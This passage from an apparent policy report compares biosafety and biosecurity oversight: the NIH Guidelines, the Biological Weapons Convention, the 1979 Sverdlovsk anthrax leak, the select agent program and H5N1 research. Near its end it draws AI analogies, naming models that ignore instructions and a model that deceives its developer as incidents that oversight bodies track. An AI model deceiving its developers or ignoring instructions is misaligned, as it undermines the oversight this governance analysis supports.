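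Berg later defended that choice in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), an essay for the Nobel Prize website. Berg wrote that misuse had still seemed far off, while the safety of the experiments was an immediate question and the one scientists themselves had raised. But a working group on plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry genes between bacteria, had warned the conference that military use might be the greatest danger and asked for a treaty against it. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argued that the organizers had reduced a political question about controlling a new technology to a technical one about containment, which biologists could settle among themselves.

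Both accounts could be right. The scientists had only four days to agree on containment, and those who wanted to avoid legislation also had a reason to keep the agenda narrow. But misuse was closer than Berg thought. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a secret program to apply the new genetics to weapons. A session on weapons probably would not have exposed that program, since anyone who knew about it could not have spoken. But it might have changed what American biologists asked about one another's experiments, because the rules that followed Asilomar kept to the conference's agenda.

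### How the NIH Guidelines work

The NIH Guidelines match precautions to the organism and to what the researcher plans to do with it. The first version, published in 1976, already had four levels of physical containment. Later versions also sort germs into four risk groups:

- Risk group 1 contains organisms that don't cause disease in healthy adults.
- Risk group 2 contains those that cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable.
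- Risk group 3 contains those that cause serious or lethal disease, for which a treatment may exist.
- Risk group 4 contains those that cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment.

A biologist who wants to add a gene to salmonella, which is in risk group 2, would normally start from containment level 2. This level requires restricted access and a safety cabinet for any step that might create a spray. The biologist then has to consider what the new gene could do. If it might make the infection harder to treat, the work may need level 3, where air flows into the laboratory and not out. At level 4, staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets.

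The institutional biosafety committee at the biologist's university checks this reasoning. At least two of its members must have no other connection with the university. Some experiments need the committee's approval before they begin. The version of the Guidelines in the Federal Register (1994) let others start as soon as the scientist notified the committee, and it exempted a further group entirely. The committee can demand stricter containment, but it needs NIH's approval to allow a lower level.

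NIH's main sanction is to withdraw funding. A university that depends on federal grants has good reason to comply, but a company that takes no NIH money can ignore the Guidelines. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including those without NIH funding, but most places never did the same.

The system also relies on people to report their own mistakes. In 2016 a graduate student at Washington University, working alone in a level 3 laboratory, pricked a finger with a needle while developing a vaccine against the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya. The student reported the accident only after falling ill and being diagnosed, according to *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024).

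This procedure does not require the committee to ask whether the biologist might want to hurt someone. It does cover some experiments that would interest a weapons maker. For instance, the Guidelines require special approval from NIH before anyone makes a germ resistant to a drug that doctors need to control the disease. But that requirement is based on the harm the germ would do if it escaped, so a weapons scientist with excellent containment could answer every question on the form well.

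Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) noticed that governments had begun to expect more of them. NIH's *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) included a question about how new federal biosecurity initiatives had changed the committees' duties. Yet NIH (2018) later proposed amending the Guidelines' statement of purpose to clarify that the Guidelines focus on biosafety.

### A ban that depends on purpose

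The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on March 26, 1975, a month after Asilomar. Countries that join promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also promise not to make equipment for delivering such agents as weapons. The convention does not include a list of forbidden germs.

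Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers organisms that nobody had imagined when diplomats wrote it, including the ones that worried the plasmid group. It also allows ordinary medical research, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, or even study how the spores spread through the air if the aim is to protect people from them.

The same exception makes cheating hard to prove. A tank of anthrax looks the same whatever its owner intends, so an inspector would need to know how much the laboratory grows, what equipment it has and whether both fit its explanation, but the Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

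The Biological Weapons Convention's ban does not cover accidents. If a vaccine laboratory carelessly let anthrax escape and people nearby died, its government would not have broken the treaty.

Still, the Convention may have done more good than its reputation suggests. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. But even if the norm against these weapons discourages most countries from acquiring them, it doesn't reveal which countries are violating it.

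### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In early April 1979, people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Ural Mountains now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was possible because people can catch anthrax by eating infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the Convention's first review conference, and the Soviet government again blamed meat.

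Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on biological weapons, talked with Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found their account of the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and a team of American and Russian colleagues went to the city to check it. They published their results in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994).

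The secret police had taken the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from an official list of people who had died, interviews with survivors and relatives, and gravestones. They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They tried to find out where each patient had lived and worked, and marked those places on a map.

Most of the patients had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday, April 2, two days before the first patients fell ill. If meat had been the cause, the cases should have followed the places where people bought and ate it.

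Autopsy evidence also counted against the meat explanation. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and tissue samples, which showed the kind of chest damage that inhaled spores cause. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military facility. Patrick and Barton put the death toll slightly higher, at 70.

Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons program, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the error occurred when a worker removed a clogged air filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Alibek wasn't there and heard the story from colleagues. If it is true, one of the best-known violations of an arms control treaty came to light because somebody didn't tell the next shift that the filter was missing.

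Patrick and Barton report an earlier accident in 1971, when smallpox escaped from a Soviet weapons facility near the town of Aralsk and killed three people. The government concealed that outbreak as well.

### What each system could have detected

The NIH Guidelines did not apply to Sverdlovsk. They cover genetically altered organisms and bind institutions that receive American grants, and the Soviet military received none. It is more useful to imagine a similar committee at Compound 19, with the same questions to ask and outside members free to talk. The table compares what that committee and the Convention could have found.

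| Event | A safety committee on the NIH model | The Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| A worker leaves out a filter | Could find it through a report or an inspection | Has no rules on laboratory practice |
| Spores escape and kill neighbors | Could trace the release and order repairs | Treats the deaths only as a clue to a possible violation |
| The plant grows more anthrax than peaceful work needs | Would check that the containment was adequate for the amount | Prohibits it, but sends nobody to look |
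| Officials blame meat | Could contradict them if its members could speak safely | Lets other countries complain |

The committee would have done fairly well on the accident. It might have learned a great deal about the weapons and still had no reason to act, since a plant can make weapons very safely. The Convention banned the weapons but had no way to find out whether a country had broken the ban.

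Meselson and colleagues essentially conducted an accident investigation. They used addresses, autopsies and wind direction to establish where the anthrax came from, and their findings were the best public evidence about a deliberate weapons program. An agency that dealt only with weapons would have needed the methods of epidemiologists, who mostly study outbreaks that nobody caused on purpose.

Even so, the map alone couldn't prove a violation. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak, and a laboratory might hold that much to test a vaccine. Evidence of the plant's purpose had to come from other sources, such as President Boris Yeltsin's 1992 statement that military work had caused the deaths and later accounts by people who had run the program.

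Members of the Convention learned from the episode and agreed in 1986 to exchange information each year about high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. However, governments write these declarations themselves, and a government that was willing to blame meat in 1980 could have made the same claim in a declaration.

### Negotiations in Geneva

Diplomats spent much of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the Convention. The talks stopped in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defense secrets without catching countries determined to cheat. Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when member states created a working group to recommend improvements.

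The group is close to finishing a text. By the end of its August session, delegations had agreed or provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of it, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group has five working days to settle the rest, in a last session scheduled for December 7 to 11. It works by consensus, so one country can block the whole text, and if the text fails, agreement on individual paragraphs lapses too. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

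Disagreement over transfers of biological materials and equipment is another obstacle. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some countries want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might contribute to a weapon.

An agreement would create two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to organize international assistance, but it would not provide for inspectors. The verification passages that delegates were completing in August describe what future discussions of the subject might cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". A few individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports,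 thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, because investigating alleged use would fall within its scope.

### NIH's proposed replacement

NIH proposed a much larger change to its own system on August 19, when it published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. The policy would cover biomedical laboratory research with all biohazards, including natural germs that cause human disease, toxins, and prions (misfolded proteins that cause some fatal brain diseases). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments until October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

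The bacterium that causes tuberculosis can kill, but it isn't a select agent, and the current Guidelines don't cover a laboratory that grows it unaltered. They do require a committee's approval if the laboratory adds a harmless marker gene. The draft would require review in both cases. However, it would no longer cover genetically modified plants or plant diseases that don't affect people, which people worried about attacks on crops would see as a gap.

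CITI Program (2026), a company that trains research staff, describes three tiers of review:

1. NIH and the local committee would both have to approve some work with new or poorly understood germs, and certain first requests to lower containment.
2. The full committee would review most other research.
3. One member or a small group could approve lower-risk work on the committee's behalf.

The new third tier would cover work such as experiments with natural germs in risk group 2 and with well-characterized cell lines, according to NIH's comparison of the two policies (2026). The time saved could go to more dangerous experiments.

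The draft would apply to privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money. It would still not cover companies that receive none, and NIH has asked for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. They would also have to post reports on a public website, including reports of minor incidents that NIH never receives. Under NIH's *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026), the reports should identify only the scientist in charge. A new national center would collect confidential accounts of near misses, and NIH would not use them to punish anyone unless the incident had led to an infection or a release into the environment. NIH would thus try to protect candor while holding the power to take away a laboratory's funding, which supporters of separate institutions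 think is hard to do.

The draft contains little on biosecurity. Its purpose includes the "secure conduct" of research, and NIH asked for comments on how enforcement might address "any biosecurity challenges". The most alarming experiments fall under a separate policy on dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes pathogens more harmful). NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page presents the two policies together.

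A laboratory might not have to report a stolen tube, depending on its containment level. NIH would require a report of "any incident" at the two highest levels, which is broad enough to include theft. For level 2, its summary lists infections, releases that could endanger the community, injuries that need specific treatment, and violations such as working without approval. Readers could disagree about whether that list covers theft. The committee would oversee more laboratories than before, but it would still focus mainly on accidental releases.

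### Mandate or access?

Opponents of separation can point to two systems that each missed the other's risk. Their supporters' inference is too quick, because a body can overlook a danger for two different reasons. It may not look, or it may not be able to see. Roughly:

chance of noticing = chance of getting access × chance of looking for the risk, given access

Separation mostly affects whether a safety body asks about weapons once inside a facility, while secrecy and politics mostly affect whether it gets in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outside safety body at Sverdlovsk had a 2 percent chance of getting into Compound 19 and a 50 percent chance of asking about weapons once inside. It would then notice the program 1 percent of the time. Giving it a duty to ask would raise that to 2 percent at most. Raising its chance of access to 50 percent, with no change in its mandate, would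 raise it to 25 percent.

An American university is closer to the opposite case. Suppose its biosafety committee sees 90 percent of the relevant experiments but considers misuse in only 10 percent of those it sees. It would notice 9 percent of the problems. If the committee were required to consider misuse and did so 80 percent of the time, it would notice 72 percent.

On this reading, secrecy explains most of what happened at Sverdlovsk. A merged Soviet agency for biosafety and biosecurity would have answered to the same government, which controlled the plant, the hospital records and the press. Politics explains most of the Biological Weapons Convention's weakness, because governments chose to leave verification out. The Chemical Weapons Convention also targets deliberate harm, but governments gave it inspectors who visit chemical plants, so a mandate limited to misuse doesn't rule out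 verification.

Separation more plausibly caused the omission in the NIH Guidelines. The committees already worked at the relevant institutions and read descriptions of the relevant experiments. The organizers of Asilomar openly set misuse aside, and NIH's later proposals still focused mainly on biosafety. But a broader duty would work only if committee members could carry it out. Issues in Science and Technology observes that few biosafety practitioners know much about biosecurity, or vice versa, and warns that mingling the fields could weaken both. If members asked about misuse without knowing what to look for, the 72 percent figure would be much too optimistic.

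Researchers could test some of this by reading the minutes that NIH has required committees to post for every meeting since June 2025. If members often mention theft or misuse and then drop the subject as somebody else's job, the mandate is probably the obstacle. If they never mention it, they may lack the knowledge, and a new mandate without training would change little. If NIH adds a clear biosecurity duty to its final policy, comparing minutes from the same universities before and after the change would provide better evidence. For secret programs, researchers would need internal records that show whether safety staff knew about forbidden work and who told them to keep quiet.

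The same question applies to the AI mandates described earlier. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA assesses models' hacking skills even if developers don't volunteer, so it has some access but a narrow mandate. Asking it to also measure how readily models ignore instructions could therefore add a good deal. CAISSI has neither an explicit mandate for loss of control nor a right to see developers' models, so a wider mandate would fix only one of the two problems. The EU's AI Office has rules that cover both risks and the power to demand information. If it still neglects one of them, the cause will be something other than its mandate or access, such as its staff's expertise or its superiors' priorities.

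## What do security rules cost safety and research? The select agent program

The NIH Guidelines deal mainly with accidents and the Biological Weapons Convention deals with weapons, but the Federal Select Agent Program covers both. It applies the same rules to every American laboratory registered to hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins that could do the most damage if misused. Congress passed the underlying laws because it feared terrorists, but the program now regulates safety in those laboratories too. It is the longest-running American example of using a law about attacks to handle accidents.

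### From mail-order plague to Tier 1

Before 2001, American rules for biological research centered on biosafety, according to Reppy (2004). The main exception grew out of a 1995 mail order by Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacist groups, who bought three vials of plague bacteria from a Maryland supplier. Possessing the bacteria was not a federal crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had placed the order.

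Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts that the act told the health department to list dangerous agents, control their transfer and set training requirements for the people who work with them. From April 1997, laboratories had to register before they shipped or received a listed agent, but a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to report it.

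Because of that gap, the FBI had no national list of the places that kept the anthrax bacterium when it investigated the anthrax letters of 2001, and had to compile one during the investigation.

Congress then passed two laws within eight months. The Patriot Act made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a legitimate purpose. It also barred "restricted persons", such as people with serious criminal convictions, from having select agents, according to the National Academies. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required laboratories to register if they merely possessed an agent, and gave the Department of Agriculture (USDA) similar powers over diseases of animals and plants. The new rules took effect in February 2003.

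In 2012 the program put 13 agents, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox, into a stricter category called Tier 1. A laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent must judge whether employees are trustworthy before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterward. It needs at least three physical barriers around the agent. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they do.

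### What a laboratory has to do

Suppose a university wants to study plague. It has to do the following:

1. It submits a form that names the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which the university must usually renew every three years.
2. The FBI checks each of those people against criminal, immigration and other records. The clearance also lasts three years.
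3. The university writes a security plan, a biosafety plan and a plan for emergencies, and trains its staff in all of them.
4. It keeps an inventory of its stored samples and records who handles them.
5. It gets permission before shipping a sample, and before certain experiments, such as making an agent drug-resistant.
6. It reports any theft, loss or release immediately.

According to its 2024 annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with access at the end of that year. The FBI identified 18 applicants as restricted persons, including seven who were in the country illegally, six who had serious convictions, and three who used illegal drugs. Inspectors made 196 visits. They can suspend or revoke a registration but did neither in 2024.

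Two agencies run the program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles agents that threaten people, USDA handles those that threaten animals or crops, and they share those that threaten both people and animals. They don't separate accidents from deliberate misuse, and the same inspectors check both the safety cabinets and the locks.

This gives safety rules an unusual reach. Batalis lists the main American controls on biological research and finds that the select agent program is the only one that does not depend on federal funding. A company that keeps plague bacteria must have a biosafety plan and let inspectors in, even if it is not covered by the NIH Guidelines. Congress probably would not have granted that power in 2002 if its only concern had been laboratory accidents such as needle pricks.

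### Papers per million dollars

Scientists expected the rules to be expensive. When the government released its draft in December 2002, it estimated that the rules would cost each institution $23,400 to $730,400 in the first year, as Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents*. The larger worry was that the rules could leave society more vulnerable to the same germs by hindering research on vaccines and treatments, an argument that *Pathogen Security* attributes to the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman.

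In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, M. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure the damage. They compared publications on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after the laws. Some comparisons also included *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

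Several predicted harms did not appear. The number of papers rose, and more organizations worked together. American scientists did not leave the field in large numbers, and no small group of institutions came to control it, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010). But authors entered and left select agent research faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

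The cost of a paper also rose sharply. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, said in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and only 3 afterward. The cost of an Ebola paper roughly doubled.

The rules may not account for all of that difference, because funding rose sharply around the same time. NIH spending on defense against biological attack rose from tens of millions of dollars in 2001 to more than a billion two years later. Suppose, with invented budgets, that anthrax researchers published 170 papers on $10 million a year before the laws and 300 papers on $100 million a year afterward. Papers per million dollars would fall from 17 to 3, although total output had nearly doubled. If $50 million of the new budget paid for equipment, training and vaccine trials that led to no papers, the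 other $50 million would have produced 6 papers per million, twice the measured rate, under the same rules.

Comparing anthrax with *Klebsiella* can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the surge in money, because *Klebsiella* researchers got neither. Salmonella would be a better comparison because NIH made it a biodefense priority but it isn't a select agent, so its researchers could get the money without the rules. If papers per dollar fell as much for salmonella as for anthrax, the rules would be a poor explanation for the drop.

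The same laws covered anthrax and Ebola, so the difference between them is also a reason for caution. Ebola researchers already worked in the most tightly controlled laboratories, so the rules may have changed less for them. Or, because anthrax was the germ in the letters, it may have attracted more money than researchers could quickly turn into papers.

Interviews give a better idea of how the rules affected daily work. Researchers told Casman that they spent research money on guards, cameras and walls, and had to record exact volumes even when moving bacteria between containers in the same room. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, told Grant that getting into the highest-containment laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to enter a lower-level laboratory for training. Some of that delay came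 from requirements the Army added to the national ones.

Working with foreign partners was also a problem, though not always. Hensley waited nine months for a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier, because the sample was in Germany. Yet Dias and colleagues found that American Ebola researchers wrote more papers with foreign scientists after 2002. Such collaboration fell, however, in anthrax research that did not use live, dangerous bacteria, where the select agent rules should have mattered least. Caution or confusion about the rules may have affected research that the law did not cover.

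These burdens can be much greater for some agents than for others. Valley fever, a lung disease caused by a soil fungus, makes about 50,000 people ill each year. Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes how the rules halted an Arizona microbiologist's research on it. A hospital that identified a select agent in a patient's sample had a few days to send it to a registered laboratory or destroy it, and destroying it was easier. The government removed the fungus from the list in 2012 because anyone can collect it from Arizona soil, which makes it hard to keep from terrorists.

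Nobody has a good estimate of how much the rules have hindered safety and research overall. *Opportunity cost case studies* (2018) proposed a framework for tracing a rule's indirect effects on biodefense, partly to guide the collection of data that could show what the rule had done.

### 273 releases and no thefts

In 2024, laboratories reported nine losses of select agents, no thefts, and 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill. A needle prick or a scratch from an infected animal counts as a release, even if nothing leaves the room.

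Registered laboratories reported 83 of the releases. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as those in hospitals, where a technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn later that it contained a select agent. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterward, 876 worked in these unregistered laboratories. Guards and FBI checks could not have protected them, because nobody knew the agent was there.

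Reports were much rarer at first. HHS and USDA counted 83 thefts, losses and releases combined in almost four years, from February 2003 to December 2006. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense Indicators* cites 233 potential exposures or releases in the program's report for 2015 alone. The number of registered laboratories has mostly fallen since then, so better reporting probably explains more of the increase than worse accidents do. The count may soon drop because it no longer includes exposures to *Brucella*, bacteria that hospital laboratories often find in patients. The government removed all three listed species in January 2025.

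The absence of known thefts is harder to interpret. The rules may deter thieves, almost nobody may want to steal a pathogen, or thefts may go unnoticed.

Inventories are a poor way to detect biological theft. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* points out that a thief needs only a small amount of a living organism and can grow the rest. An employee who takes a drop from a tube and puts the tube back leaves the count unchanged. All nine losses in 2024 involved material that was listed in the records but could not be accounted for. Eight turned out to be record-keeping problems, and the laboratory found the missing material in the ninth.

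How much the zero tells us depends on the chance of noticing. If k thefts occur and laboratories notice each one with probability d, then

chance of no reported thefts = (1 − d)^k

Suppose 10 thefts had occurred. If laboratories noticed half of all thefts, the chance that they would miss all 10 would be about 1 in 1,000, so the absence of reports would be reassuring. If they noticed only 5 percent, the chance would be about 60 percent, and the absence of reports would provide little reassurance. The program could estimate the detection rate by asking a cleared employee to remove a marked, harmless sample and seeing whether anyone noticed. Without such tests, zero reported thefts could mean that the security program works, that it is unnecessary, or that it fails to detect thefts.

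Deliberate misuse also deserves attention, even though the count is 273 releases and no thefts. The program reports that regulated work has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness in the general public since 2003, whereas the anthrax letters killed five people in a few weeks.

### Accident reports under a security law

The 2002 act also limits what the public can learn. Subsection (h) of the U.S. Code section titled *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* bars federal agencies from releasing certain records in response to Freedom of Information Act requests. The protected records include registrations that show which laboratory has which agent and descriptions of a laboratory's security measures, both of which could help a thief.

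The subsection also bars agencies from disclosing any notification of a theft, loss or release. An agency can withhold a laboratory's identity from an inspection report only if it decides that disclosure would endanger public health or safety, but no such test applies to release notifications. It must refuse a request for the report of a needle prick even if the report would be of no use to a thief. The ban also covers agencies that fund the research and receive the information from a laboratory, according to the program's copy of the text, *Freedom Of Information Act*. Congress backdated the ban to 1996 (U.S. Congress, 2002).

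Congress gets an annual count of thefts, losses, and releases of select agents, but the public at first did not. The advocacy group Judicial Watch had to use a records request to obtain reports such as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021). The program began publishing its own annual reports in 2016. These give national totals and don't list where accidents happened, so people who live near a laboratory can't use them to check on it.

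In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella* while cleaning a chamber used to infect animals. The university did not report the infection to CDC for more than a year. It came out because the Sunshine Project, the group that had wanted a single framework for biosafety and biosecurity, requested the university's records under Texas law. The federal ban does not override that law. CDC then suspended the university's select agent research, and the university paid a $1 million fine. *Strengthening Security and Oversight at Biological Research Laboratories* (Greenberger, 2009), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, discusses the case.

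In 2015 USA Today reporters used state records, committee minutes and requests to individual institutions to identify more than 200 high-containment laboratories and hundreds of accidents. Federal officials would not name the laboratories with the most serious violations.

Reporters had an easier time learning about accidents reported to NIH. The Intercept used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain thousands of pages of NIH incident reports, which revealed that a student at Washington University had caught chikungunya from a needle in 2016. Chikungunya isn't a select agent. If the needle had carried one, the notification to the select agent program would have been exempt from disclosure under the Act.

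Even auditors with legal access had trouble counting the times laboratories had tried and failed to kill a select agent. The program knew of 10 cases from 2003 through 2015, and in 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found 11 more. The program had no standard definition of such a failure and its reporting form had no question about it, so secrecy was not the main problem.

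### Live anthrax at CDC

One such failure happened at CDC itself in June 2014. A laboratory in Atlanta needed dead anthrax to test a faster way to identify bacteria. A scientist treated the bacteria with acid, put some on a plate to check for growth, and saw none after 24 hours. The rest then went to colleagues in laboratories with lower containment, who worked on it without the protection that live anthrax requires.

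The scientist tried to sterilize the plate, but the sterilizer door stuck, so the plate went back into the incubator. Eight days after the experiment, someone noticed anthrax growing on it. Dozens of employees were at risk of exposure and many took antibiotics, but nobody fell ill. CDC later concluded that the samples it had sent out were probably dead, because they had spent 24 hours in the acid, compared with only 10 minutes for the bacteria on the plate.

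The laboratory had registered and its staff had passed their FBI checks, but it had no written procedure for killing anthrax that had been tested and approved by a supervisor. It also used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have been enough. Guards and background checks could not have corrected these mistakes, though the biosafety half of the rules was supposed to.

The accident was also a security failure. The select agent rules stop applying once an agent is dead, so a laboratory that wrongly believes its anthrax is dead stops applying the required locks, inventories and clearances to live anthrax. In 2015 the Army discovered that a laboratory in Utah had made the same kind of mistake for about a decade and had shipped live anthrax around the country and abroad. Someone who worked at one of the receiving laboratories could have stolen it without breaking in.

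The program changed its rules in 2017 to require laboratories to test their methods for killing select agents and to certify the results. It could do this quickly because it already had authority over laboratory safety. Still, the program was built around controlling access, and it wrote detailed rules on this basic laboratory procedure only after 14 years and two embarrassing accidents.

### The insider

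Defenders of the security rules can point to the anthrax letters that prompted them. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's institute in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors filed charges, so no court tested the evidence.

If the FBI was right, better biosafety would not have prevented the attack. Ivins knew how to handle spores and had permission to be in the laboratory. Only measures that addressed motive and access, such as watching employees' behavior or forbidding them to work alone, had much chance of stopping someone in his position.

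Part of the FBI's case was genetic. The anthrax in the letters contained a few bacteria with unusual mutations. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples from laboratories and found the same four mutations in eight of them, all of which it traced to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a National Research Council committee that reviewed the science found these results consistent with the flask being the source, but said they did not prove it, because the same mutations could have arisen separately in other cultures. The committee did not judge the rest of the evidence, including Ivins's late hours in the laboratory, so it took no position on whether he was guilty.

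The Ivins case supports security rules in general more strongly than it supports the ones Congress passed first. FBI checks began in 2003, and Ivins kept access to anthrax until late 2007. The checks search official records for convictions and immigration problems, but Ivins had no record that would have made him a restricted person. The Tier 1 rules on trustworthiness fit the case better, because supervisors and colleagues can notice problems that don't appear in official records. But those rules may make a troubled scientist less willing to seek treatment.

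The response to the letters also increased the number of potential inside attackers. GAO (2009) found that agencies had expanded high-containment laboratories after 2001 without a coordinated strategy. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reported concern that this growth was raising the risk of accidents and creating more targets for people inside and outside the laboratories. If each of the roughly 8,900 people with access had a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the country would expect about one attempt every 11 years. Halving the number of people with access would double that interval and probably prevent some accidents too.

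### Which costs come from combining the two aims

Most of the problems researchers complained about would exist in any strict security program. A separate biosecurity agency would still require guards, background checks and inventories, and foreign laboratories would still hesitate to send samples. Splitting the program might even add paperwork, because a university would have to register twice and prepare for two inspections.

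The same is largely true of the fear of reporting a loss. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials were missing. The FBI investigated, and prosecutors brought 69 charges. A jury acquitted Butler of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him of 47 other offenses, most of them about research money, and he went to prison. Other scientists could easily conclude that correcting the inventory quietly is safer. But a missing vial may have been stolen, so the FBI would want to hear about it whichever agency received the report.

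The merger causes a more distinctive problem by using one list for both safety and security. The government mainly lists agents for the harm they could do in an attack or a large outbreak, which is a poor guide to what endangers a laboratory worker. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after catching a weakened strain of plague in the laboratory. The strain was exempt from the select agent rules because it was normally harmless, but Casadaban had an undiagnosed blood condition that made it deadly. Safety rules that apply only to listed agents will miss such cases. Congress could fix this by giving the same inspectors a longer list for safety than for security, without creating a second agency.

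Accident reports are also secret because the law combines the two aims, but only one clause is responsible. It exempts reports of releases from disclosure along with reports of thefts and losses. A separate safety agency would probably have had ordinary disclosure rules, as NIH does. A single agency covering both aims could have them too if Congress applied the danger test for inspection reports to reports of releases. The agency could then publish what went wrong and how the laboratory fixed it, while withholding where the agent is stored.

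Legislators writing AI laws face the same choice. California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, whether a person stole a model's weights or the model deceived its developer on its own. The public will get an anonymized annual summary, much like the select agent program's. For now, it gets less than that from CAISSI, which has stopped publishing its evaluations. Some incident reports will contain details an attacker could use. California could withhold those details and release the rest, but its exemption covers the whole report.

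## Can one review weigh both risks? Gain-of-function research

The select agent rules control who may hold a dangerous pathogen, but they mostly don't address whether anyone should make one more dangerous, which is what the dispute over gain-of-function research is about. The dispute began in 2011 over the risk from terrorists, but within three years it was mainly about accidents. The US government has since tried to have the same reviewers consider both risks.

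### A biosecurity board reads two papers

In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The scientists wanted to find out whether it could start spreading easily between people and what health officials should watch for in wild viruses. NIH helped fund the work.

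Before the papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature*, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether publication would help attackers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

Nobody found a good way to carry out that advice. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had a legitimate use for the details, so someone would have had to approve readers in many countries and trust them all to keep the details secret. In March 2012 the board looked at revised papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed, and board members had heard more about how the findings could help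 officials monitor wild viruses.

The board could consider only misuse, and the viruses already existed by the time it saw the papers. Leaving out details might have hindered an attacker, but it could not have stopped an infected laboratory worker from carrying the virus home. Better containment would have reduced the risk of such an accident without keeping the published methods from an attacker. A decision made before the experiments began could have addressed both risks, because blocking the experiments would have left no virus to escape and no methods to publish.

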